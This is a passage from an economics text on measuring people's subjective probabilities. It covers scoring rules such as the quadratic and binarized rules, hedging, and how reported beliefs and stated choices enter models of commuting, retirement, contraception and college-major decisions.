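Choice expectations become more useful when the question describes the circumstances. Suppose a researcher asks, "If the bridge jammed one morning in ten, what is the percent chance that you would take it?" A commuter whose dislike of the bridge is equivalent to 24 minutes of travel should say about 27 percent, and one who has nothing against it should say about 80 percent. Because the question specifies how often the bridge jams, the answer reveals the commuter's preference, if they accept the premise and can predict their own behaviour.

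Some questions are about outcomes that depend on both a person's choices and events outside their control. Kosar and O'Dea note that the chance of working at a given age can depend on whether an employer makes an offer and whether the person accepts it. Survival can depend on how well people choose to look after themselves.

To explain a choice, a researcher needs to know what the person thought would follow from each option, including the ones they turned down. The researcher can learn this by asking conditional questions. For a student choosing between statistics and history, the researcher could ask, "If you took statistics, what is the percent chance that you would pass?" and then ask the same about history. Without the "if", the answer would also depend on how likely the student is to enroll. A student who is 90% sure of passing statistics if they take it, but has only a 50% chance of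 enrolling, should give a 45% chance of passing statistics this year, which understates how well they think they would do in the course. Economists have used conditional questions to ask students what they would earn after different choices about college.

The condition can also be an event. HRS interviewers ask workers to suppose that they lose their job this month, then ask for the chance of finding an equally good one in the same line of work within a few months. Researchers can combine these answers with unconditional ones. If a worker reports a 20% chance of losing their job and a 60% chance that the next one would be at least as good, the implied chance of losing it and ending up with something worse is 8% (20% × 40%).

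### Paying people for accurate answers

Survey researchers rarely pay people for accurate answers. To do so, they would have to find out what happened, which could take decades for a question about living to 75 and is impossible for a question about a course the student never takes. In a laboratory, experimenters can usually check the outcome within minutes, and they often pay for accuracy to encourage honest and careful answers.

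Paying people in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a person reports the chance of rain and receives $10 times that probability if it rains, or $10 times the remaining probability if it stays dry. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn $5.80 by reporting 70% and $7 by reporting 100%.

In 1950 Glenn Brier devised a better one to encourage weather forecasters to be honest. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, describe this quadratic scoring rule as the most commonly used. If a person reports a probability r, the rule pays

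1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it doesn't.

The payment falls with the square of the error, so large errors cost disproportionately more. If the person's true belief is p, the payment they expect on average is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p + p² − (r − p)²

Only the last term on the right depends on the report r. That term is zero when r equals p and reduces the payment otherwise, so an honest report earns the most on average. The table shows the payments, multiplied by $10, for someone who believes the chance of rain is 70%.

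| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 65% | $8.78 | $5.78 | $7.88 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, should report 70%. Many people are risk-averse and would accept a slightly lower average for a safer payment. Reporting 50% removes all the risk, because it pays $7.50 whether or not it rains. Reporting 65% instead of 70% lowers the average payment by only 2.5 cents and narrows the gap between the two possible payments from $4 to $3. A common way to model risk aversion is to assume that a person values x dollars at the square root of x. That person's best report is about 65%, or about 35% if they think the chance of rain is 30%.

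Paying people for their stated beliefs in this way makes their reports depend on their preferences as well as their beliefs, which is the problem that asking was meant to solve. Some researchers try to correct for this by first paying people under the same rule to report probabilities that the experimenter has told them, then using the errors to adjust later reports.

### Paying with chances of a prize

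Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed changing the payment instead. Under their rule, a person wins either a fixed prize, say $10, or nothing. (The smaller prize need not be zero.)

1. The person reports a probability r.
2. The experimenter finds out whether the event happened and calculates the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it did and r² if it didn't.
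3. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The person wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number.

If the event happens, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)², where r is the reported probability. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − r². These are the formulas from the quadratic rule, with probabilities of winning in place of amounts of money. For someone who believes the event has probability p, the overall chance of winning is 1 − p + p² − (r − p)², which is again highest when the report is honest (r = p). Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a 79% chance of winning if they report 70%, and a 75% chance if they report 50%.

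Risk aversion no longer matters, because there are only two possible outcomes and a person can't trade a smaller prize for a safer one. Anyone who prefers $10 to nothing should want the best chance of getting it. Schotter and Trevino explain that some such randomness is unavoidable, because no rule that pays a fixed amount for each outcome can guarantee honest reports from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown.

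In Hossain and Okui's experiment, participants reported probabilities whose correct values the researchers could calculate, and the reports were more accurate under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh confirmed this result in *Replication* (2020) when each participant used only one of the rules. However, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in *Belief Elicitation* that participants made frequent errors when they had clear information about the binarized rule's incentives.

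Another method resembles Savage's comparison of bets. The person reports a probability of rain, and the experimenter draws a number t between 0 and 100. If t is no higher than the reported probability, the person gets a bet that pays $10 if it rains. If t is higher, they get a lottery ticket with a t% chance of $10. Reporting their true belief ensures that they get whichever option they think is more likely to pay. Suppose someone believes that rain has a 70% chance. If they report 50% and t is 60, they get a 60% ticket when they would rather have the bet on rain. If they report 90% and t is 80, they get the bet and miss an 80% ticket.

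### When people have a stake in the event

These rules assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. That is not true for the market trader, who thinks the chance of rain is 25% but finds money three times as useful on wet days. Under the binarized rule, the trader gives a win in the rain a weight of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and a win in dry weather a weight of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Because these are equal, the trader's best report is 50%, the same wrong answer that Savage's method gives. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem unless the researcher already knows the person's utility function completely. An unpaid survey question gives the trader no financial reason to report 50%.

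Experimenters can create such a stake themselves when they pay people both for a choice and for their stated belief about how it will turn out. Suppose a player has chosen to rely on a partner, and will get $10 if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise. The player thinks cooperation has a 70% chance, and the experimenter also pays up to $10 for the reported belief under the quadratic rule. An honest report brings a total of $19.10 if the partner cooperates and $5.10 if not. If the player's utility is the square root of the total payment, the best report is about 58%, which brings $18.24 or $6.64. The player gives up some money if the partner cooperates in return for more if the partner doesn't, which economists call hedging.

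Experimenters can remove the motive to hedge by paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random afterwards. The player then never receives both payments, so one can't insure against the other. Under a quadratic scoring rule, risk aversion would still pull the player's reported probability towards 50%, so the experimenter would also need the binarized rule.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) found that hedging wasn't a major problem unless participants could easily see how to hedge and had a lot to gain from it, in which case many did. Some participants also expected others to hedge and changed their own play in response, so hedging can distort the choices in an experiment as well as the reported beliefs.

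## How stated beliefs enter a model of choice

The simplest way to use a stated belief is to put it into the formula for expected utility. In the commuter's equation, the researcher could not separate the expected bridge time from the dislike of the bridge using choices alone. Once commuters report the chance of a jam, the researcher can calculate the expected time.

Take two equally large groups of commuters who face the same road and bridge. People in one group report a 10% chance of a jam and take the road on 27% of mornings. People in the other group report 50% and take the road on 80% of mornings. Suppose for now that everyone has the same preferences. If q is the reported chance of a jam, the equation is

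log-odds of taking the road = k × (20 + 60q + d − 40)

Here d is the dislike of the bridge in minutes, and k is the sensitivity, or how much each minute of advantage adds to the log-odds. In earlier examples k was 0.1, but now the researcher can estimate it.

| Reported chance of a jam | Expected bridge time | Share taking the road | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 minutes | 27% | −1 | k × (d − 14) = −1 |
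| 50% | 50 minutes | 80% | 1.4 | k × (d + 10) = 1.4 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 24k = 2.4, so the sensitivity is 0.1 per minute. The dislike is then 4 minutes.

Real data contain many different reports, and no single pair of values fits them all exactly. Researchers therefore often use maximum likelihood. For any trial values of k and d, the equation gives the probability of each choice that people made. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and the estimates are the values that make it largest. Computers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With 100 mornings from each group, and with P₁₀ and P₅₀ as the two groups' predicted probabilities of taking the road, it is

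27 ln P₁₀ + 73 ln(1 − P₁₀) + 80 ln P₅₀ + 20 ln(1 − P₅₀)

This reaches its maximum of about −108 when k is 0.1 and d is 4. Raising d to 15 lowers it to about −130.

Now suppose the bridge actually jams on 10% of mornings, and a second researcher assumes rational expectations and so gives everyone an expected bridge time of 26 minutes. Across both groups, people take the road 53.5% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.14. Because the expected time no longer varies between people, the researcher can't estimate their sensitivity to it from their choices and has to take the figure of 0.1 from elsewhere. The equation 0.1 × (26 + d − 40) = 0.14 then gives a dislike of about 15 minutes, almost four times the correct figure.

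If the city then convinced everyone that the bridge jams one morning in ten, the first researcher would expect the share taking the road to fall from 53.5% to 27%, and the second would expect no change.

In this example, choices alone could not identify the preferences, but adding the reported beliefs does. Where choices alone would be enough, belief data can still reduce the estimate's margin of error. Belief data can also help test a model. Two groups are just enough to estimate the two unknowns, so testing the model takes a third group. If that group reports a 30% chance, the model predicts that its members will take the road 55% of the time. If they took it 80% of the time, something in the model would be wrong.

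Using reports in this way assumes that people's answers convey what they really believe, as Kosar and O'Dea note, following Manski. The calculation above also assumed that everyone has the same tastes, or at least that tastes are unrelated to beliefs.

### Modelling the reports as well as the choices

*Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) argued against putting stated beliefs straight into the formula. The researchers ran the ultimatum game over 10 euros with a representative Dutch internet panel. Each of 377 proposers chose one of eight splits, from keeping everything to giving everything away, with no equal split. The researchers then asked the proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. They asked some proposers, chosen at random, how many would reject each offer instead.

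Proposers gave lower acceptance rates when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection. They had already made their offers, so the wording of the question can't have influenced what they offered. At least some of the reported rates must therefore have differed from the beliefs behind the offers.

Bellemare and his co-authors responded by modelling the offers and the reports together. Leaving aside the limits at 0 and 100%, the part about beliefs is

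belief = average for this offer and this kind of person + personal optimism

report = belief ± effect of the wording + reporting error

The model adds the wording effect for questions about accepting and subtracts it for questions about rejecting. If average acceptance is 40% with one wording and 50% with the other, the model estimates the average belief at 45%. The researchers had to assume that the true average lies halfway, because this cannot be confirmed from the reports alone.

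The proposer chooses an offer based on the belief, not the report. An offer's expected utility is the believed chance of acceptance times the utility of the split, because a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The utility of a split is the proposer's own payoff, minus one penalty if the proposer gets less than the other player or another penalty if the proposer gets more. The size of each penalty varies from person to person. A random term allows for offers that don't have the highest expected utility.

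Optimism and the two penalties may be correlated, and the model estimates how strongly. For each proposer, a computer draws many possible combinations of these traits, calculates how probable the person's offer and reports would be under each one, and averages these probabilities. The estimates are the parameter values that make the whole data set most probable. The model also uses the answers of the 335 responders, who said which offers they would accept. They knew what each answer would lead to, so their choices reflect tastes and not beliefs.

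Personal optimism accounted for about 36% of the otherwise unexplained variation in reports, and reporting error accounted for the rest. Ignoring errors this large can make the effect of beliefs look smaller than it is. Optimistic proposers were also less bothered by getting less than the other player, so a researcher who used the reports directly in the formula would have mistaken some of that difference in taste for an effect of belief.

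Bellemare and colleagues tested the model on 260 other people, who played the dictator game, a version in which the other player has to accept the offer. Beliefs about acceptance don't matter there, so the model's predictions depend only on the estimated tastes. These predictions came closer to the actual offers than those from a model with rational expectations.

### When beliefs and tastes go together

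The two groups of commuters show how much harm such a link can do. Suppose that people who expect jams also tend to dislike the bridge for other reasons. The group that reports 10% slightly prefers the bridge, by 6 minutes, while the group that reports 50% dislikes it by 18 minutes. If the sensitivity is 0.05, the log-odds are

0.05 × (26 − 6 − 40) = −1

0.05 × (50 + 18 − 40) = 1.4

These are the same log-odds as before, so the data fit either a sensitivity of 0.1 with identical tastes or a sensitivity of 0.05 with tastes that differ between the groups. Even accurate reports of beliefs would not settle which is right.

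Changing the same people's beliefs would help. Suppose the researcher tells the second group that the bridge jams only one morning in ten, and they believe it. Their expected bridge time falls by 24 minutes. If the sensitivity is 0.1, their log-odds of taking the road fall by 2.4 and they take it 27% of the time. If the sensitivity is 0.05, their log-odds fall by 1.2 and they take it 55% of the time. Their dislike of the bridge stays the same, so it doesn't affect the change in log-odds.

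Kosar and O'Dea describe what economists call an information experiment, in which Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar (2015) asked students what they expected to earn at 30 if they took a degree in each of several subjects. The researchers then told them what graduates in each subject earned and asked again. They compared the change in each student's expected earnings with the change in that student's stated chance of choosing each subject. Comparing different students, as most survey studies do, would have exaggerated the effect of earnings, because students' tastes for subjects were correlated with their expectations about pay.

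The second round of belief questions matters because people don't always adopt the number they hear. If the second group's reports fell only to 20%, their expected bridge time would fall by 18 minutes, and the researcher should compare the change in behaviour with that 18-minute drop. The information also must not change people's tastes. An announcement that engineers had rebuilt the bridge might change people's view of the traffic and also reassure those who were afraid of the bridge.

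### Beliefs about the rest of one's life

People deciding how much to save or when to retire need beliefs about several things, many years ahead. In a simple model that Kosar and O'Dea set out, a person chooses each year how much to spend and whether to work. The value of being in a given position this year is

V(this year) = the largest possible value of [u(spending, leisure) + β × s × E V(next year)]

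The discount factor β measures patience, and s is the probability the person assigns to surviving to next year. E is an average over next year's possible wages and government benefits, weighted by the person's own probabilities. If the researcher replaces the person's probabilities with the true ones, the model becomes a rational expectations model.

The discount factor and the probability of survival enter this equation only as a product. Suppose each period lasts ten years, and someone has a discount factor of 0.95 but believes they have only a 60% chance of surviving the next period. They give that period a weight of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A researcher who instead used the 80% chance from official life tables would estimate the discount factor at 0.57 / 0.8, or about 0.71, and would mistake the person's pessimism about survival for impatience.

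Surveys usually ask about survival to only one or two ages, so researchers have to estimate the chances for the years between. Suppose a 65-year-old reports a 60% chance of reaching 75 and a 30% chance of reaching 85. The implied chance of getting from 75 to 85 is 30/60, or 50%. If the yearly risk is constant within each decade, the yearly chance of survival is about 95% in the first decade and 93% in the second. The researcher can use these figures directly in the model.

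van der Klaauw and Wolpin (2005), in *Social Security and the Retirement and Savings Behavior of Low Income Households*, instead treated survival answers as something for the model to explain. They used HRS data on 593 single people and 525 couples. Few people in the sample died during the study, so deaths alone said little about how the risk rises with age. The researchers estimated a formula for the yearly risk, based on age, sex, race, health and health insurance, mostly from people's stated chances of living to 75 and 85.

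Retirement posed a similar problem, because only about a fifth of the sample had reached 62, the earliest age for a Social Security retirement pension. But respondents had stated the percent chance that they would work full-time after 62, and the chance that they would leave a bequest of more than $10,000 or $100,000. For any trial set of preferences, the model can calculate probabilities for these outcomes by simulating many possible futures from a person's present circumstances and counting, for example, how often the person works past 62.

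Maximum likelihood would have been slow here. Much of the information about people's wealth and past work was missing, and the researchers would have had to average over all the values it might have taken. Two simulation methods avoid this:

- With simulated moments, the researcher picks some summary figures, such as the share of people working at 60 and the average stated chance of working after 62. The estimates are the preferences that bring the simulated figures closest to the real ones, usually by minimising a weighted sum of squared gaps.
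- With indirect inference, the researcher matches simple statistical relationships instead of averages. One might be a regression that relates the stated chance of working after 62 to health, education and past work.

van der Klaauw and Wolpin used indirect inference. They simulated each household 20 times and looked for parameters under which the same relationships fitted both the real and the simulated data. This gave 706 conditions to satisfy as nearly as possible, of which 173 came from questions about expectations.

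The model matched the answers about survival fairly well but did worse on those about work. It understated married men's reported chance of working full time after 62 by 12 percentage points and overstated married women's by 17. The researchers included these answers among the data they fitted the model to, so gaps this large suggest a fault in the model, the answers, or both.

They also tried to estimate what people expected the government to do. A household that saves heavily may fear cuts to Social Security or may just be patient, and its behaviour gives little evidence of which. But respondents had also said how large a benefit they expected. Suppose someone's past and likely future work would entitle them to $10,000 a year under current rules, but they expect $9,000. Even this answer leaves some of the belief undetermined, because it fits a 40% chance of a 25% cut and a 20% chance of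 a 50% cut equally well.

The estimates implied that people in the sample expected no change in Social Security's rules. This is weak evidence that they had confidence in the program, because the model's predicted benefits were already below stated expectations, by 30% for single men and 47% for single women. Adding a fear of cuts to the model would have widened the gap.

### Using stated choices

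The answers about working after 62 are choice expectations, which show what a person thinks they will find best later, given what they know now. An actual choice shows what the person thought best with the information they had at the time. Both can be data for the same model.

Wilbert van der Klaauw (2012) used choice expectations to test a model of who becomes a teacher and then to estimate it more precisely. His data included what work people said, at an average age of 25, they would be doing at 30. According to Kosar and O'Dea, he first estimated the model from actual careers alone and found that its predictions agreed with what people had said. He then added those answers to the estimation, which hardly changed the estimates but reduced their margins of error.

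A model that uses such answers has to allow for errors in them. Otherwise, if one person names a job other than the one the model predicts, that answer has a probability of zero, and so does the whole data set. The researcher also has to decide what an answer measures. Van der Klaauw treated the job people named as their most likely one. Researchers who asked migrants how long they wanted to stay in Germany treated the answer as a median. Percent-chance questions avoid this choice because the answer is a probability that the model also contains.

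Answers about hypothetical situations can replace observed choices altogether. Suppose a commuter reports a 27% chance of taking the bridge if it jams one morning in ten, and a 10% chance if it jams three mornings in ten. The expected bridge time rises from 26 to 38 minutes, and the log-odds of taking the road rise from 1 to 2.2. The sensitivity is therefore 0.1 per minute, and the dislike of the bridge is equivalent to 24 minutes. The researcher has estimated one person's preferences without observing any trips or assuming that other people share those preferences.

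Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Charles Manski (2010) used this approach to measure what people would pay for a more reliable electricity supply. They asked for percent chances because a described situation always leaves something out. The commuter doesn't yet know whether it will rain that morning or whether there will be an errand near the road, but will know when choosing a route. Economists call this resolvable uncertainty, and a commuter who has to name one route can't express it.

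Answers of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds, and many people who give them are probably rounding. Blass and his co-authors therefore fitted medians instead of averages. If five people answer 0, 10, 30, 50 and 60, the median is 30 whether the researcher treats the first answer as 0, 1 or 5.

To estimate each person's preferences separately, later researchers asked each person about many situations, as many as 42 in some surveys, at the risk of tiring people out. They also kept using the logit rule to describe resolvable uncertainty, mainly for convenience. Méango and Girsberger (2023), in *Just Ask Them Twice*, showed that neither the large number of questions nor the logit rule is necessary for a choice between two options.

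Suppose a student reports a 60% chance of choosing a private job over a public one with equal pay. If the public job paid 100,000 CFA francs a month more, the student would put the chance of choosing the private job at only 40%. The student therefore sees a 40% chance that the private job will be worth no more than the public one, and a 60% chance that it will be worth at most 100,000 francs a month more. This implies a 20% chance that its advantage lies between zero and 100,000 francs a month. Asking about other pay differences would fill in the rest of the distribution, which need not have any particular shape.

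Doing this for every student would again take many questions, so the researcher can instead vary the pay at random between students and ask each of them once. If 70% of those who could earn the extra 100,000 francs in the public job give the private job a 50% chance or less, then for 70% of students the private job's median advantage is at most 100,000 francs. This inference requires only that the situations are assigned at random and that higher pay makes a job more attractive.

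To find out how much each student values a particular feature, such as job security, researchers need to ask a second question. Suppose the private job is worth nothing extra to one student and an extra 100,000 francs to another. With better security, it is worth an extra 100,000 francs to one of them and 200,000 to the other, but we don't know which is which. Both students may value security at 100,000 francs, or the first may value it at 200,000 and the second at nothing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same students about both versions of the job, but not by asking different students about each.

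Méango and Girsberger applied the method to 587 final-year students at two selective institutions in Côte d'Ivoire and found large differences in how much the students liked public-sector jobs. The method recovers preferences as students state them, so it can predict behaviour only if students would act as they say.

Stated choices can be useful even when people misjudge what they will do. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (Méango, 2023) proposed using stated choices to find people with similar tastes. Suppose a researcher wants to know how poor health affects whether older people work. Half the people in a survey are in good health and half are in poor health. Half say they will probably work in most situations, and half say they probably won't.

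| | Share working, good health | Share working, poor health |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they will probably work | 90% | 80% |
| People who say they probably won't | 50% | 40% |

Poor health lowers the share working by 10 points in each row. But suppose three-quarters of the healthy people are in the first row and three-quarters of the unhealthy people are in the second. Then 80% of healthy people and 50% of unhealthy people work, a gap of 30 points. Comparing people who gave similar answers removes the part of the gap that comes from tastes. This works even if everyone overstates their chance of working, as long as people with different tastes give different answers. If tastes differ in several ways, the survey has to ask about at least that many situations.

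Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, extended the idea to cases where one survey records what people say and another records what different people do. The two surveys give a range for the effect instead of a single figure. In the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), the probabilities people stated implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices showed a smaller effect, and adjusting for tastes changed that estimate little.

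### What people will believe after a change

A perfect estimate of people's preferences is not enough to predict how they will respond to a new policy, because the policy may also change their beliefs. Suppose the city adds a lane to the bridge, which halves the true rate of jams from 10% to 5%. The commuters who reported a 50% chance of a jam have a sensitivity of 0.1 and a dislike of 4 minutes, as in the first estimate. How many of them will still take the road depends on how likely they think a jam is with the new lane.

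| What these commuters come to believe | Chance of a jam | Expected bridge time | Share taking the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 50% | 50 minutes | 80% |
| Jams are half as common as they had thought | 25% | 35 minutes | 48% |
| The true new rate | 5% | 23 minutes | 21% |

A survey taken before the lane opened would not show which row is right. Kosar and O'Dea point out that researchers who don't model how people form expectations in effect assume that those expectations stay the same, as in the first row. Assuming rational expectations gives the last row. That assumption at least supplies a belief for any policy, which is one reason economists find it hard to give up.

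Bonhomme and Denis (2023), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, offer a way to include changing beliefs without estimating a full structural model. They relate people's spending to their current income, their wealth and the probabilities they give to different future incomes. Because they follow the same people over time, they can account for lasting differences in taste. They then split the effect of a new tax into the part due to lower current income and the part due to lower expected income.

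Suppose a 10% fall in current income lowers spending by 3%, and a 10% fall in expected future income lowers it by another 4%. A one-year tax of 10% would then reduce spending by about 3%, and a permanent one by about 7%. A researcher who looked only at current income would predict the same fall in spending for both taxes.

Bonhomme and Denis applied this method to Italian survey data and found that beliefs mattered for the predicted effect of a tax. But they had to assume how beliefs would change, and in their calculations people facing a permanent 10% tax lower their whole range of expected incomes by 10%. That may be reasonable for a simple, widely known tax, but a similar assumption would be bolder for a new traffic lane or a pension reform that few people understand. The method also assumes that the policy doesn't alter how people turn beliefs into choices or how they later revise their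 beliefs.

A researcher could ask about the new beliefs directly: "If the city added a lane, what would the percent chance of a jam be?" People may find this hard to answer, especially if the policy is unlike anything they have seen.

Another approach is to estimate how people learn. Kosar and O'Dea describe a study in which Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks (2020) compared truck drivers' repeated forecasts of their own mileage with the miles they then drove. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that drivers revised their forecasts more slowly than the rules of probability imply. A model with such a learning rule can predict how beliefs will change after conditions change. But estimating the rule requires reports from the same people over a long period, and a rule estimated from people's own experience may not describe how they respond to a government announcement.

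## What measured beliefs changed in estimated preferences

An economist can test how much belief data matter by estimating the same model twice, once with the beliefs people report and once with accurate ones. Yang Wang (2014) did this for smokers deciding whether and when to quit. According to Kosar and O'Dea, smokers underestimated how much smoking would shorten their lives. When Wang assumed that they knew the true risks, they were estimated to be substantially less patient than when the model used the beliefs they reported.

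### When people get the odds wrong

Suppose a smoker is on the verge of quitting. Smoking is worth 2 units of pleasure to them now, and being alive in 30 years will be worth 40 units. They think smoking lowers their chance of living that long by 10 percentage points. If D is the weight they give today to something 30 years away, then

2 = D × 0.10 × 40

This gives D = 0.5, or a discount factor of about 0.977 a year. If smoking really lowers the chance by 25 points, a researcher who assumes the smoker knows this will get D = 0.2, or about 0.948 a year.

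The two estimates lead to different predictions about health warnings. If D is 0.5 and a warning convinces the smoker of the true risk, the expected loss from smoking rises from 2 units to 5, which is a good reason to quit. The researcher who estimated D at 0.2 would expect the warning to do nothing, because in that model the smoker already knows the true risk.

Kosar and O'Dea describe work by Rawley Heimer and colleagues (2019), who found that young people underestimated how long they would live and old people overestimated it. As a result, the young saved less, and the old spent their savings more slowly, than they would have with accurate beliefs. A researcher using official life tables could easily mistake this behavior for impatience among the young and a strong desire among the old to leave money to their children.

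A mistake like this can also reverse a conclusion about a policy. Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman (2020) studied how a US school district assigned children to schools. Under the district's system, parents could sometimes do better by not listing schools in their true order of preference. The alternative is a strategy-proof system, in which an honest list is always best.

Rewarding strategy can help match students to schools, because when asking for a popular school means risking a place at a decent one, the families who ask tend to be those who want it most. But this works only if families know their chances of admission. The researchers surveyed households about those chances and estimated a model in which families could be wrong about them. They found that a strategy-proof system would make families better off overall. A planner who assumed that families knew their chances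 would have wrongly concluded that it would make them worse off.

In a hypothetical example, a family values a popular school at 10, a local school at 6 and the school they will get if they miss both at zero. Under the old system, they believe that listing the popular school first gives them a 70% chance of a place there. The true chance is 20%, and if they miss, the local school will be full. They correctly believe that listing the local school first would give them a 90% chance there. They compare expected values of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so they list the popular school first.

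A researcher who assumes the family knew the chance was 20% has to conclude that the popular school is worth at least 27 to them, because 0.2 × 27 = 5.4. Suppose the district switches to a strategy-proof system. More families list the popular school first, so the chance of getting in falls to 5%, but a family that isn't admitted still has a 50% chance at the local school.

| | Value of the popular school | Old system | New system |
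|---|---|---|---|
| The family's real preferences | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 6 = 3.35 |
| The researcher's estimate | 27 | 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 | 0.05 × 27 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 6 = 4.2 |

The family would gain from the change, but the researcher thinks they would lose, having mistaken overconfidence for a very strong preference.

### When people are right on average

Beliefs can matter even if people's errors cancel out. For *Pill, Patch or Shot?* (2008), Adeline Delavande interviewed women face to face about what might follow from using each method of birth control, including pregnancy, side effects and sexually transmitted disease. On average, the women's expectations agreed with what happens in the population, but they varied widely between women.

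Suppose the pill has an 8% failure rate, and one woman thinks it is 2% while another thinks it is 14%. Both think the failure rate of injections is 5%. If they care only about avoiding pregnancy, the first will choose the pill and the second injections. A researcher who assumes they both believe the accurate 8% can explain their different choices only by supposing that they have different tastes.

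If everyone has the same beliefs, the researcher also can't easily separate a method's effectiveness from anything else that all its users experience, such as having to remember a daily pill.

Delavande combined the women's expectations with the contraceptive methods they used, and found that effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. The model also used what the women said they would be willing to pay, to allow for differences in how they felt about getting pregnant. Kosar and O'Dea report that the estimated preferences depended on whether the model used women's own beliefs or gave everyone the same accurate ones.

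Jochem de Bresser (2021) compared two versions of a model for predicting how people would respond to a pension reform in the Netherlands. One version used life tables, and the other used people's own expectations of survival, which varied from person to person. The second version better explained the reform's effect on retirement.

To see why, suppose two workers can each delay retirement by a year. They would give up leisure worth 1 unit for a larger pension, worth 1.8 units if they live to 85 and nothing if they don't. A reform then raises the 1.8 units to 2.4. One worker thinks the chance of reaching 85 is 30% and the other thinks it is 70%, while the life table gives both 50%.

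| Chance of reaching 85 | Expected gain before the reform | Expected gain after the reform | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (one worker's belief) | 0.54 | 0.72 | Retires either way |
| 70% (the other's belief) | 1.26 | 1.68 | Works on either way |
| 50% (the life table, for both) | 0.90 | 1.20 | Starts to put off retirement |

The life-table model has the right average and still predicts that both workers will change their plans, when neither does.

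### Pay and the choice of a degree

Having people's beliefs does not guarantee a good estimate of their preferences. The information experiment on college students is the best evidence of this, because the researchers could compare two ways of using the same students' answers. Wiswall and Zafar (2011, revised 2014), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, surveyed 488 undergraduates at New York University in 2010. The students considered four groups of subjects, as well as the possibility of dropping out. For each one they gave:

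- the percent chance that they would graduate in it
- what they would earn on average at 30 if they did and were working full time
- the percent chance of earning at least $35,000, and at least $85,000
- how they would rank in ability, out of 100, among people with that degree

They also answered questions about working hours, marriage and the earnings of a future spouse.

The students then saw figures for the earnings and employment of real 30-year-olds. On average, they had overestimated the pay of women with economics or business degrees by 31%, and of men with those degrees by 17%. They then answered the questions about themselves again, and lowered the earnings they expected for themselves in economics and business by an average of 12%.

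Wiswall and Zafar first compared different students, using only the answers they gave before receiving the information. Doubling the earnings a student expected from a subject, relative to the humanities, was associated with roughly three times the odds of choosing it. They then compared each student's answers before and after the information. By this measure, doubling expected earnings raised the odds by only about 11%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When they excluded earnings revisions of more than $50,000, which may have been mistakes, the estimate was 21% and statistically clearer.

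The gap arises because students who like business also tend to expect to earn well in it, and only the second comparison removes the effect of liking business.

The full structural model, which covers earnings up to age 55, shows the same pattern. The table gives the percentage increase in the chance of graduating in a subject when expected earnings in that subject rise by 1% in every year.

| Version of the model | Economics and business | Engineering and computing | Humanities and arts | Natural sciences |
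|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in each student's answers | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| First set of answers only | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Students assumed not to mind risk | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The bottom row shows what the questions about $35,000 and $85,000 contributed. Students expected business and engineering to pay well but were also less sure what they would earn there. In the main model, they dislike that uncertainty strongly. Their estimated risk aversion implies that when someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth about a thirtieth as much to them, which is towards the high end of earlier estimates. When the model leaves out this uncertainty, students appear to care far more about high average pay.

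Noise in the answers could also make the estimated effect of a change look too small. Wiswall and Zafar checked this with a separate group who answered twice without seeing new information. Their answers were so consistent that noise could explain very little of the gap. Wiswall and Zafar also followed up with 115 of the original students about two years later. These students' beliefs and choices of subject were closer to the answers they gave after seeing the figures than to those they gave before, which suggests that the information had a lasting effect.

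The experiment can't rule out that the figures changed something the survey didn't ask about. A page of salaries might make students focus more on money, or lead them to think that well-paid jobs are more stressful. The effect is also small partly because students further into a degree find it harder to switch, and the model counts this difficulty as part of their taste for the subject. Among students in their first two years, doubling expected earnings raised the odds by about 20%.

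### Stated plans and later careers

The choices in that experiment were students' own predictions of what they would graduate in. Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues (2014, revised 2017), in *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice*, followed students long enough to see which careers they entered. In 2009 they surveyed 173 male undergraduates at Duke University. For every combination of six subject groups and six career types, each man estimated the chance that he would enter the career and what he would earn in it ten years after graduating. By 2016 the researchers had traced the occupations of 167 of the men, using LinkedIn, alumni records and a follow-up survey.

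Based on the men's actual occupations, doubling expected earnings in a career multiplied the estimated odds of choosing it over a career in education by about 2.8. Based on the probabilities the men had stated as students, the figure was about 2.6. The difference is well within the margin of error.

This is encouraging for using stated choices when real ones are years away. It is less informative about beliefs, because both estimates use the same expected earnings and Arcidiacono and colleagues did not estimate a version with actual pay instead.

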